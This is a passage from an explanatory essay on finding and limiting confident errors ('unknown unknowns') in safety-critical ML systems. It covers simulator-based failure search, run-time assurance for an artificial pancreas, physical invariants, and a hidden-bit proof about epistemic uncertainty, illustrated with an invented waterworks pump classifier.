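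*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people a better starting point by summarising the classifier's confident predictions as simple rules. It then challenges workers to find cases that satisfy a rule but have a different label. For the pump, one rule would be "vibration above 9 mm/s and a bearing above 20 °C means a worn bearing". A pump technician could name other causes of that vibration.

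### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) automate the choice of cases to check. Their method works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It groups similar inputs into clusters and requests true labels for examples from them from an oracle, in practice a person. It chooses which cluster to sample next using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own choices.

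In the waterworks, the readings labelled "worn bearing" might form a large cluster around 6 mm/s and 75 °C and a small one around 12 mm/s and 45 °C. If a mechanic opened one pump from the small cluster, they would find that the label was wrong, and the next pumps to check would be those with similar readings.

This works only if the log already includes pumps with cracked impellers. The errors must also have a pattern, and Lakkaraju and colleagues limit the problem to unknown unknowns that come from systematic biases in the training data. If the company has seen only one cracked impeller, there is no cluster to find. The method suits a trial period or a large fleet better than the last week before release.

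### Searching in a simulator

Engineers can create dangerous situations in a simulator without endangering anyone. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that Wang and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. It starts from a recording of an expert's drive, with the paths of all the other road users, the lidar data and a map. It then alters the acceleration and steering of one or more of the other vehicles and simulates the resulting lidar data. It runs the complete driving system on this data and scores the outcome for collisions, traffic violations and passenger discomfort. After many attempts, it keeps the alteration with the worst score.

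According to Dietterich, the altered traffic raised the number of collisions by 376%. After retraining on the original data plus the new cases, the system collided in 17.7% of cases, and he leaves open how much additional rounds would improve it. These rates are far higher than normal driving would produce, because the search is designed to find the worst case. Altering vehicle behaviour leaves far fewer possibilities to search than altering pixels, but it requires very realistic simulated sensor data.

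Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use what they learn from each test to choose the next. They fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For any untested input x, this surrogate model predicts the probability of failure, f(x), and its own uncertainty about that prediction, σ(x). The engineers also supply p(x), which describes how likely each input is in operation. Each round then runs three tests:

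1. The first test explores, by choosing the input with the largest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the number of the round and α is a constant. As t grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the search gradually reaches unlikely inputs too.
2. The second looks for the edge of a failure region. It favours inputs where f(x) · (1 − f(x)) is large, and this product peaks where failure and success are equally likely.
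3. The third draws an input from the predicted failure regions, with likelier inputs and surer failures coming up more often.

Here the Gaussian process measures epistemic uncertainty about where the system fails, not about labels. If its estimate is wrong, the result is a wasted simulation.

Moss and colleagues tried the three rules separately on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, one more likely than the other. Each entry in the table is the average of five runs of 90 tests.

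| Rule | Share of tests that failed | Relative error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Refine the edge | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Sample failures | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Without exploration, a search can keep testing the first failure region it finds and miss others. A high share of failed tests therefore doesn't prove that the search was thorough.

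Moss and colleagues applied their search mainly to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produced the images, and the search varied the glide slope between 1 and 7 degrees and the distance to the runway between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles. A test counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway. After 333 rounds, the network had failed 571 of 999 tests, or 57.2%. Dietterich contrasts this with 0.6% for random samples, but nobody appears to have run those tests. Moss and colleagues estimated the probability of failure in operation at 0.58% and calculated that 999 random tests would have produced about six failures.

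The 57.2% measures how well the search targets failures, and is a poor guide to how often the aircraft would miss a runway. The method estimates that rate by weighting each predicted failure by its likelihood in operation. The assumed glide slopes follow a normal distribution around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, so at equal distances a failure at 5 degrees counts about one three-thousandth as much as a failure at 3 degrees. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, and suggest learning the distributions from flight data. They also propose repeating some of the safer tests in a real aircraft to check the simulator. Their work supplements an application for certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

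Dietterich also proposes a search of the gaps between training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, it looks for the mixture at which the trained function f differs most from a straight line:

max over α of |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − αf(x₁) − (1 − α)f(x₂)|, with α between 0 and 1

If the largest difference is small, the function behaves well between the two. If it is large, engineers create an example at that point, label it and retrain. For complex scenes, he would mix descriptions of the scenes instead of their pixels. The method could catch a classifier that behaves erratically among familiar cases, but mixing pump recordings can't produce a vibration of 12 mm/s if none of the recorded pumps shook that hard.

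### Generated scenarios

Simulator designers have to model each object and each kind of weather. Large generative models could reduce that work, because they have already learned what many kinds of scenes look like. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) names two kinds of model as possible sources of training data: large vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures.

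Generative models could also help with verification, where engineers try to prove that a network's answer stays correct for every change within some range. The usual proofs cover simple changes to an image, but no simple formula describes how a change in the weather alters a picture. The National Academies suggest that a generative model could learn such changes and engineers could then verify the network against it, and they point to 2023 work by Wu and other researchers as a promising start. The proof would hold only for the kinds of change the model had learned. The techniques also lag well behind current perception systems, since researchers still compare them on small data sets such as CIFAR-10.

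Engineers also cannot be sure what generated images leave out. An engineer who requests a stop sign in a snowstorm has already thought of snow, so the image tests a known condition. If the engineer leaves the scene unspecified, the model may produce something the engineer had not considered, but it will presumably favour scenes like those in its own training data. The National Academies list it as an open question whether generative models can add the variety that a data set lacks.

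### The loop during service

Dietterich takes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson the idea that safety is a problem of control. The controller is not a piece of software but the people who build, operate and regulate the system. They have to detect disturbances and correct for them, and an unknown unknown is one such disturbance. In his proposal, the work continues for as long as the system is in service:

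1. Operators record anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it harms anyone.
2. Engineers diagnose which components contributed. For this they need a causal model of the system that includes how information flows through it.
3. They repair the fault. Sometimes it is enough to collect examples and retrain the classifier, and sometimes they have to redesign the whole system.
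4. They validate the changed system before it returns to service.

A classifier needs to be validated again after retraining. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, so a classifier that has learned to recognise cracked impellers may have become worse at something else.

Near misses are easiest to record when the hazard is already known. Engineers can put a safety margin around each hazardous state and log every time the system enters that margin, for example by braking very hard. Dietterich points out that this method leaves out an important group of near misses. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian who sees it coming jumps out of the way. The car has kept its distance, so it logs no problem. To recognise this as a near miss, the software has to work out that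 the car would have broken the rule if she had stood still.

Confident errors are also hard to log. Salay and Czarnecki describe a pattern called data harvesting, in which the system saves inputs on which the classifier has low confidence so that engineers can analyse them later. It would never save the cracked impeller's reading, because the classifier was confident about it. Salay and Czarnecki also cite a proposal to run two different autopilots in the same car and save the scenes on which they disagree. That would catch some confident errors, but not those that both autopilots make, like the error the two pump classifiers shared.

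Most of all, the loop needs someone to find out whether the classifier was right. Attenberg and colleagues distinguish processes that eventually reveal the right answer from those that do not. A bank hears from its customer about a fraudulent charge, but an advertiser may never hear about a hateful page that its filter missed. The pump is an intermediate case, because the crew that replaced the bearing had evidence that the old one was sound but may have had no way to report it. If the work order has no box for "replaced part was fine", the engineers who train the classifier may count the repair as another correct label.

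### What if nobody put it in the search?

Critics of the third view object that a search covers only the dimensions its designers include. Moss and colleagues varied two dimensions, and a million more rounds with the same two would not show how the network handles a snow-covered runway. Moss and colleagues name weather, time of day, roll angle and other airports as conditions still to add. AdvSim, as Dietterich describes it, changes how recorded vehicles move, so it would not add a woman with a bicycle to a road where the recording had none. These searches find surprising failures under conditions somebody had already thought to vary. Such failures can be deadly and are well worth finding, but most are not unknown unknowns in the strict sense. The National Academies acknowledge the same difficulty in novelty detection, where designers collecting test data struggle to anticipate how novelty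 will enter the domain.

The reply is that outside testers and real-world conditions introduce dimensions that the designers did not list. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples of rare hate speech, and few designers would have included either as a setting in a simulator. The testers should come from outside the team because colleagues who wrote the list together are likely to overlook the same things. For the pump, a few mechanics from other waterworks would probably have been enough.

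Vehicles in service can record situations that nobody imagined, and a larger fleet encounters rare ones more often. Suppose a situation arises once in ten million hours of driving. A hundred test cars, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would encounter it about once in fifty years, while a hundred thousand customers' cars, each driven 500 hours a year, would encounter it five times a year. But those cars carry members of the public, and the first encounter may be the accident that the search was supposed to prevent. The records also contain only what the sensors can measure. Dietterich lists insufficient sensors among the causes of new perception failures, and two pump sensors that don't measure sound will never record a fault that changes only the sound.

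The reply is therefore right that a search can go beyond the designers' list, but the best way to find new entries is through exposure to the hazard. Someone also has to act on what is found in service. Uber's own operators had told the company about jaywalkers, but it changed the software to allow for them only after the crash.

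## Fourth view: physical knowledge and system design should limit the harm

The first three views all depend on an ensemble, a detector or a tester identifying the unfamiliar input. Supporters of the fourth view expect some of these inputs to go undetected, so they want the whole system to avoid serious harm even when its classifier is confidently wrong. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends treating learned models as unreliable components and holds that engineers cannot assure safety by analysing the model alone.

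The case for this view is that a machine can usually do harm in only a few ways, even though there is no limit to how strange its inputs can be. Engineers at the waterworks can list the harm a shaking pump could cause, such as a burst pipe, a flooded room or a broken part flying off, even if they can't list every fault that makes a pump shake. If they can block those outcomes directly, they don't have to foresee the causes.

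### Adding physics to a learned model

In *Safety in the Face of Unknown Unknowns*, Kshetry and Varshney propose "algorithm fusion", which combines a learned model with engineering knowledge of the physical system. The result falls between a purely data-driven classifier and a purely rule-based one. They want decisions to stay safe when the classifier is confidently wrong, and they give wastewater treatment plants as an example. They call the paper conceptual, so it offers no evidence that fusion works in a plant.

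An invented tank shows what physical knowledge can add. The tank is closed, its base measures 20 m², and meters record the water flowing in and out. Because water neither appears nor vanishes, the level h must obey

20 · dh/dt = inflow − outflow

Suppose a tank's flowmeters show an inflow of 30 m³ per hour and an outflow of 40. The level should fall by half a metre per hour, but the level sensor shows it rising by 0.2 metres per hour. At least one reading is wrong, even if a classifier labels the plant "normal" with 99% confidence. The gap is 14 m³ per hour, and two flowmeters accurate to 2% could explain at most 1.4. The system can therefore disregard the label and call a technician, without needing a recorded example of a broken sensor. However, this check doesn't show which of the three readings is wrong, and it fails if the tank has an unmetered pipe.

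Engineers call such a rule a physical invariant. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes how security researchers use invariants to detect attacks on cyber-physical systems. They model the normal process from data or first principles, then use a statistical detector to find deviations. Models built from first principles have an advantage with unknown unknowns, because a mass balance still holds far outside the range of the training data.

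Physics can also constrain the learned model itself. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) warns that a network can predict blood glucose with low test error without having learned the correct dynamics, because unrecorded factors influenced the data. For instance, people usually take insulin when they eat, so a network trained on incomplete meal records could learn that insulin raises glucose. As one remedy, the paper mentions an earlier network whose developers forced the effects of insulin and carbohydrates to agree with basic metabolic principles.

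Practice lags behind the recommendations, at least in wastewater treatment, which is Kshetry and Varshney's own example. *Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (2024) finds that many papers recommend hybrids of physical and learned models, but that researchers have tested few of them on data from treatment plants, with some notable exceptions.

### Four strategies from older engineering

Varshney and Alemzadeh take four strategies from general safety engineering and look for a counterpart of each in machine learning.

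| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen | A readable model that uses only causally relevant inputs |
| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry several times its intended load | Training for the worst of several possible service conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | Refusing to label an input and passing it to a person |
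| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Publishing the training data for outsiders to inspect |

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Engineers who can read a model may find such a feature and exclude it, though this usually lowers measured accuracy somewhat. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't accept an after-the-fact explanation of a complex network as a substitute for a readable model, because the network doesn't use the explanation to make its decisions. Even a readable model can be wrong. The pump classifier's formula fits on one line and vibration is causally related to pump faults, yet the formula still mislabels the cracked impeller. An engineer reading it could at least notice that the score grows without limit.

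For safety reserves, let θ stand for what the engineers don't know about service conditions. R(h, θ) is the risk of classifier h under θ, and R\*(θ) is the risk of the best classifier they could have built had they known θ. They then choose h to make one of these quantities as small as possible:

- max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor
- max over θ of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin

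Suppose a carmaker doesn't know whether a car will be used in a dry region or a snowy one. Classifier A errs on 1% of inputs in the dry region and 9% in the snowy one, while classifier B errs on 2% and 4%. The best classifier for each region would err on 1% and 3%, respectively. Relative to these rates, A's worst ratio is 3 and its worst difference is 6 percentage points, while B's are 2 and 1. B is the better choice under both formulas, although its error rate in the dry region is twice A's.

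The National Academies warn that a single model built to be robust in this way may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. They expect better results from mixing several models or switching between them. Tuning also cannot make the formula account for conditions the engineers left out, because the maximum runs only over the values of θ they included.

Physical reserves depend less on such a list. The National Academies recommend that a car give a very large safety margin to any novel object that appears able to move. Two extra metres of space protect a person in a carnival costume even if nobody anticipated that case.

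A system can fail safely only if it has a state in which it can do little harm. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh list switching to surgery without the robot, postponing the operation and restarting the system. They report that incidents continue despite these mechanisms. Many of these incidents have several causes, such as a malfunctioning instrument, an action by the surgeon and the patient's medical history.

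Procedural safeguards rely on the people and rules around the system. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a learned simulator that lets plant operators explore "what if" scenarios. Its developers trained it on records of ordinary operation at one plant, without experiments, so its answers reflect learned associations that are not guaranteed to be causal. They therefore limit it to screening scenarios and require an operator to review the results, which protects the plant only to the extent that the operator can recognise a bad answer.

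### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance pairs a capable learned controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. In its basic form, it repeats the following steps while the system runs:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

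*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the idea to a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, and falling below that range is especially dangerous. No controller can remove excess insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the simple controller can only turn the pump off. A state counts as recoverable if glucose cannot fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off.

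The monitor therefore has to act well before glucose reaches the limit. Suppose glucose is at 6 and insulin already in the body will lower it to 4.5 even if the pump stops. This state is recoverable. If the next dose would lower glucose by another 1, to 3.5, the monitor must block that dose while the current reading is still healthy.

The monitor works the same way whether the learned controller outputs a bad dose because of an unfamiliar input, a bad training run or a programming error. Engineers also have much less to verify, since a controller that only switches off a pump is far simpler than a neural network.

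However, this protection depends on how accurately the monitor's model predicts glucose. *Neural Simplex Architecture* mentions that a learned controller may perform badly when the parameters used in training don't match the real patient. The same mismatch could make the monitor's predictions wrong. If insulin acts more strongly in this patient than the model assumes, glucose might fall to 3.5 instead of the predicted 4.5. The simple controller can also cause harm, because glucose rises if the pump stays off too long.

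A car's monitor also needs data on where obstacles are and where they might go. If that data comes from the classifier, one wrong label can make both the learned controller and the monitor fail.

### Watching the physics for change

A fault can also be present when readings look normal. *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) discusses a cartridge fault in a commercial artificial pancreas that reduced insulin delivery without appearing in the pump's log. The user sees only that glucose is too high. They may respond with a correction dose, or get the pump to give one by reporting a meal they haven't eaten. Insulin then accumulates, and a large amount can reach the body in a short time and cause a severe drop in glucose.

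Their monitor begins with equations of the form

dX/dt = A · X + B · U

where X contains quantities such as glucose and insulin in the blood, and U contains outside inputs such as insulin doses and meals. Experts supply the form of the equations. A neural network whose structure mirrors them estimates the coefficients in A and B from fault-free records. In service, the monitor estimates the coefficients again at intervals and raises an alarm if they have moved too far.

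Estimated coefficients can reveal a fault that glucose readings do not, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one unit of insulin normally lowers a patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L. A fault then blocks half of each dose. The controller compensates by ordering two units instead of one, so glucose still falls by 2 mmol/L and stays in the safe range. But the log now records two units for that drop, so the estimated coefficient, which is the effect per unit, has halved.

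The three researchers tested the idea in a follow-up, *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (2024). They simulated ten cartridge faults that blocked between 20% and 80% of the insulin for 50 to 150 minutes, half of them combined with an invented meal. The monitor detected all ten, while a rival method that checked the system's output instead of the coefficients detected none. In a second simulation, an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was off by 20–25%. The monitor detected nine of ten cases, and the output check again detected none.

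In six fault-free test sets for the artificial pancreas, no coefficient differed from its trained value by more than 10%, while in every faulty case at least one differed by more than 25%. But the follow-up scored methods only by the share of faults they detected, so a monitor that sounded its alarm constantly would also score ten out of ten. Illness and exercise change how real patients respond to insulin, which could move the coefficients without any fault. At least one of the test faults was already known to the field, since the earlier paper lists angle-of-attack sensor errors among the known ones.

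Maity and colleagues call an error unknown-unknown only if the system's certification tests left it out and nobody in the field had seen it before. The cracked impeller would not qualify, because other pump engineers know that impellers crack. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, instead limit the term to changes in a system's dynamics that leave the distribution of its data unchanged, which excludes the 12 mm/s reading. They report that their newer physics-based detector beat the existing methods on eight benchmarks built around such changes and on six other real-world data sets. The result supports using physical models to detect hidden changes in dynamics, but it provides little evidence about a camera facing an object it has never seen.

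### From 97% to one error in a billion

The National Academies reach a conclusion close to the fourth view. The best image classifier they cite labels 97.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They write that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap, so engineers have to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes the study's chair, George Pappas, making the same comparison with an accuracy of "95 or 97 percent".

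The 3% is an error rate per picture, while the target is a rate of dangerous failures. Many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would be harmless on a road. But even if only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be 3 in 100,000, which is 30,000 times the target.

Redundancy among similar classifiers gives limited protection against unfamiliar inputs, which tend to mislead them together. If six classifiers each erred on 3% of inputs, independently of one another, and the system failed only when all six erred, its failure rate would be 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion. But if one input in ten thousand misled all six, the failure rate would be at least one in ten thousand, however good the classifiers were otherwise. The National Academies suggest safeguards that work differently from the camera, such as radar and lidar, which can perform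 well when camera-based recognition fails.

The National Academies claim that many safety-critical systems operate in an open world, where they will meet new things even within their approved conditions. Each learned component should therefore have its own novelty detector. Because such detectors are never perfect, the rest of the system must also allow for mistakes. For example, a car that cannot identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach, which may let the camera recognise the object. At night, it could also turn up its headlights. The National Academies also call for a loop during service like the one recommended under the third view.

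The study thus combines architecture with the other three views. Frueh reports that Dietterich, who sat on the study's committee, wants redundancy and guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. The first two views only partly solve the problem of detecting likely mistakes. A guardrail avoids this problem if it acts on a physical quantity, such as distance or pressure, instead of on uncertainty about the label.

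### What physics cannot recognise

Physical checks can miss a fault like the one in the pump. A pump with a cracked impeller can still satisfy every mass balance, since 100 litres flow out for every 100 that flow in, and a vibration of 12 mm/s beside a cool bearing breaks no law of physics. An energy balance might reveal the crack, because a damaged impeller probably delivers less pressure for the same electricity. But the waterworks would need a pressure gauge and a power meter, and its engineers would have to think of making the comparison. Engineers choose which laws to check by imagining what could go wrong, so their checks can miss the same faults that they left off the list.

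Engineers can reply that they don't need to recognise the crack, because they can stop any pump that vibrates at more than 9 mm/s, whatever label the classifier gives it. They only have to know that violent vibration destroys machines. If vibration in pumps with worn bearings is normally distributed around 6 mm/s with a standard deviation of 1 mm/s, about one in 740 readings from those pumps would also trigger the stop, which seems tolerable. The limit would have prevented the worst of the damage in the invented case, but it would miss a loose coupling that changes only the sound.

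Pedestrians are harder to identify from physical knowledge, because no physical law defines them. Mass, size and speed don't distinguish a child from a dog or a large suitcase. The usual reply is that a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, since radar and lidar measure the position of whatever reflects their signals. These sensors also have faults, as the falling drones at Pendleton showed, but lidar can still detect a person in an unfamiliar costume.

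The Tempe crash only partly supports this reply. Uber's car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away, and at its braking limit of 7 m/s² it could have stopped in about 28 metres. It had enough information to avoid an object already in its lane, but she had not yet reached the lane, and the software used the label it had assigned her to predict where she would go.

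To design a cautious car, engineers have to assume that any unlabelled object beside the road might move into the car's path. If the object is three metres from that path and could move at a running speed of 5 m/s, it could arrive in 0.6 seconds. The car is safe if it can either pass before then or stop in time. At a speed of v metres per second, it travels 0.6v metres in 0.6 seconds and needs v²/14 metres to stop. It is therefore safe at every distance from the crossing point only if v²/14 is at most 0.6v, which limits it to 8.4 m/s, or about 19 mph, even before allowing for reaction time and the car's length. If engineers assume a walking speed of 1.5 m/s instead, the limit rises to about 63 mph, but a running child would move faster than they assumed.

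Few people would buy a car that slowed to 19 mph for every lamppost. To drive faster, the car has to rely on the classifier's "lamppost" label, so it is again at risk when the classifier confidently gives that label to a person. A factory robot behind a fence or a pump with a spare can be run much more cautiously than a car in traffic, so the fourth view is most convincing where stopping causes little disruption.

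## Can training data reveal what they leave out?

A car that can't slow to 19 mph for every lamppost needs a test for when the label "lamppost" is reliable. Supporters of the first two views want to base this test on the training data, either by comparing models that fit the data or by measuring how far an input lies from the training examples. But the inputs that matter most are missing from the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which no amount of training data reduces the doubt about such an input. The paper is a single-author preprint, but anyone can check its central example by hand.

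### The hidden bit

In Young's example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Before any data arrive, a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J. When X = 0, each label is set by a new coin toss unrelated to J. When X = 1, the label equals J. The classifier trains only on examples with X = 0 and must then label an input with X = 1.

In the waterworks, X = 0 could be a reading in the overlap, where half the pumps have worn bearings. X = 1 could be a reading of 12 mm/s with a cool bearing, and J would determine whether pumps with this reading have worn bearings. This is a milder case than the cracked impeller, because the correct label is one of the classifier's two.

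1. The labels at X = 0 follow the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1. After a million of them, the probability that J is 1 is still 50%.
2. The label at X = 1 equals J, so its entropy stays at log 2, or 0.693 nats.
3. Someone who knew J would know the label. None of the doubt is therefore aleatoric, and the mutual information, the usual measure of the epistemic part, is the full 0.693 nats.
4. A single label at X = 1 reveals J and reduces the doubt to zero.

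In a noisy version, the label at X = 1 differs from J with probability ε. The epistemic term is then log 2 − h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε) is the aleatoric part. With ε = 0.1, the epistemic term is 0.368 nats. Young proves that after k labels at X = 1, this term is at most (2√(ε(1 − ε)))ᵏ, or 0.6ᵏ when ε = 0.1.

| Data collected, with ε = 0.1 | Epistemic term that remains (nats) |
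|---|---|
| Any number of labels at X = 0 | 0.368 |
| One label at X = 1 | 0.146 |
| Ten labels at X = 1 | At most 0.006 |
| 780,000 ordinary samples, if one in a million has X = 1 | At least 0.092 |

The last row covers the more realistic case in which X = 1 is very rare instead of impossible. If its share of the samples is η, at least a quarter of the epistemic term remains as long as n · η · (1 − 2ε)² is at most 1/2, where n is the number of samples. This guarantee is conservative. There is a 46% chance that none of the 780,000 samples has X = 1, and the remaining epistemic term is about 0.23 nats when averaged over the possible numbers of such samples.

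Ten well-chosen labels are therefore far more useful than hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. But choosing them requires knowing that X = 1 exists, and nobody knows this when X = 1 is an unknown unknown.

### More data or different data

Young uses the example to challenge a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal's "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". More training data never reduce the doubt at X = 1, so it isn't epistemic by that definition, yet all of it is epistemic by the usual measure. Young concludes that researchers can't keep both the definition and the measure, and divides uncertainty into three parts.

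| Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No further records from the same two sensors | Which pumps at 4 mm/s and 62 °C have worn bearings |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More records of the same kind | The proportion of worn bearings there, estimated from only twelve pumps |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Records from somewhere else | What 12 mm/s with a cool bearing means |

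Young accepts that "enough data" was always meant to include data from anywhere, but points out that reducibility then depends on where engineers may collect data, which is the point of the three-part division. Many systems still follow the literal definition and respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more ordinary samples. Researchers also validate uncertainty estimates by showing that they fall as the training set grows. Others had already observed that the source of uncertainty is separate from its reducibility, and Young claims only the proof and its quantitative consequences as new. The definition of epistemic uncertainty used here avoids the contradiction because it doesn't mention a remedy.

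More ordinary data can even increase the epistemic term. Young simulated two kinds of random function that behave identically for inputs between −3 and 3 but differ in amplitude outside that range. With noisy examples from inside the range, the epistemic term at an input of 4 rose from 0.0115 nats with two examples to 0.0145 with 32. The examples narrow down the shape that both kinds share, which makes their predictions outside the range sharper and easier to tell apart.

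Young's statistical test identifies the kind of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it falls as ordinary data arrive. The test gave the right answer in all twenty simulated trials. It can show that ordinary data help, but not that they never will, because a slow decline can look like no decline. It also needs a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic uncertainty, which Young could calculate because the problems were artificial.

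The division leaves out another remedy, describing each input more fully, as the microphone on the pump would. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) splits aleatoric uncertainty into the part that fuller input information would remove and the part that would remain. In a test where some questions to a language model lacked necessary details, the paper's score for the removable part identified those questions with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for epistemic uncertainty.

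### What ensemble disagreement measures

Young also examines ensembles, the main tool of the first view, under two opposite training conditions.

In one kind of ensemble, developers train each member on a great many simulated tasks, each with its own hidden bit. Predicting 50% at X = 1 is then the only way to minimize the loss there. Longer training brings every member closer to 50%, so their disagreement shrinks toward zero. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version, whose true epistemic term is 0.368 nats. The measured disagreement was 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

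A system that refuses low-confidence inputs would still refuse this input, because the ensemble's average is 50%. But the input now looks like a known unknown, so the output no longer shows the reason for the doubt. It is much more dangerous for classifiers to agree confidently on a wrong label, as the two pump classifiers did with the cracked impeller.

The other condition is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, which developers train on one fixed data set. Young analyses a linear model with more weights than examples. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover, so in all other directions they keep their random starting values. The variance of the members' predictions for an input x is then

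ensemble variance = α² · ‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of x that lies outside the covered directions. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ² · ‖P x‖². The ensemble's figure is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is merely a training setting. If the starting weights are ten times too small, the ensemble reports 1% of the true variance. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the measured variance matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%.

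In the same formula, changing α multiplies the variance of every input by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the inputs rank. As with evidential networks, the right ranking is enough for detection, which may help explain why ensembles did fairly well in the comparison by Hofman, Damke and colleagues. But a rule such as stopping whenever the uncertainty exceeds a fixed value is unreliable unless engineers recalibrate that value for each ensemble.

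Even the order is useless if the training examples cover every direction. Several thousand readings determine all three of the pump classifier's coefficients, so retraining it would barely change its output for the cracked impeller.

### Rare, wrong or left open

Much of the dispute comes from mixing up three questions: whether an input is rare, whether its label is wrong, and whether the data leave the label undetermined, meaning that plausible models that fit the data equally well would predict different labels. The pump example shows how the answers to these questions can differ.

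| Pump | Is the reading rare? | Is the label wrong? | Do the data leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap reading with 1,200 similar records | No | About half the time | No, the records settle the odds |
| Very worn bearing at 9 mm/s and 95 °C | Yes | No | Only if severe wear might follow a different pattern |
| Cracked impeller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loose coupling that changes only the sound | No | Yes | Not as far as two sensors can show |

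The very worn bearing has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 15.25 from the average worn bearing. This is above the novelty detector's threshold of 9.2, described earlier, so the detector would stop this pump even though the classifier labelled it correctly, but it would not flag the loose coupling.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors for neural networks don't test whether an input came from a different distribution. Class probabilities only compare the known labels, and feature scores only measure distance in the features the network learned.

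Experiments with ImageNet networks show that a network can be uncertain about familiar pictures and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is uncertain. Uncertainty scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were about as confident on unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as on familiar pictures, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

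To test features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier that sees both familiar and unfamiliar examples during training. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the oracle made errors on the harder collections. They call these errors irreducible for any method based on the same features. That slightly overstates the result, because a more flexible oracle might find a boundary that a linear one can't. The errors are still a bad sign for detectors trained without unfamiliar examples.

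A few features often account for most of the useful difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Keeping only the best features for a given collection of unfamiliar inputs raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the features that worked best for detecting one collection made detection worse on two others. Engineers therefore can't choose the right features without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

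A one-dimensional example makes the same point about density models. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs scores each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A bad model centred far to the left scores inputs as less familiar the further right they are, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. Moving the centre of the unfamiliar inputs to −2 leaves the perfect model's AUROC at 0.855 but lowers the bad model's to 0.079.

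Adding an "other" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but was less reliable with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In their tests, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A car using it could detect more unfamiliar objects but recognise fewer snow-covered stop signs.

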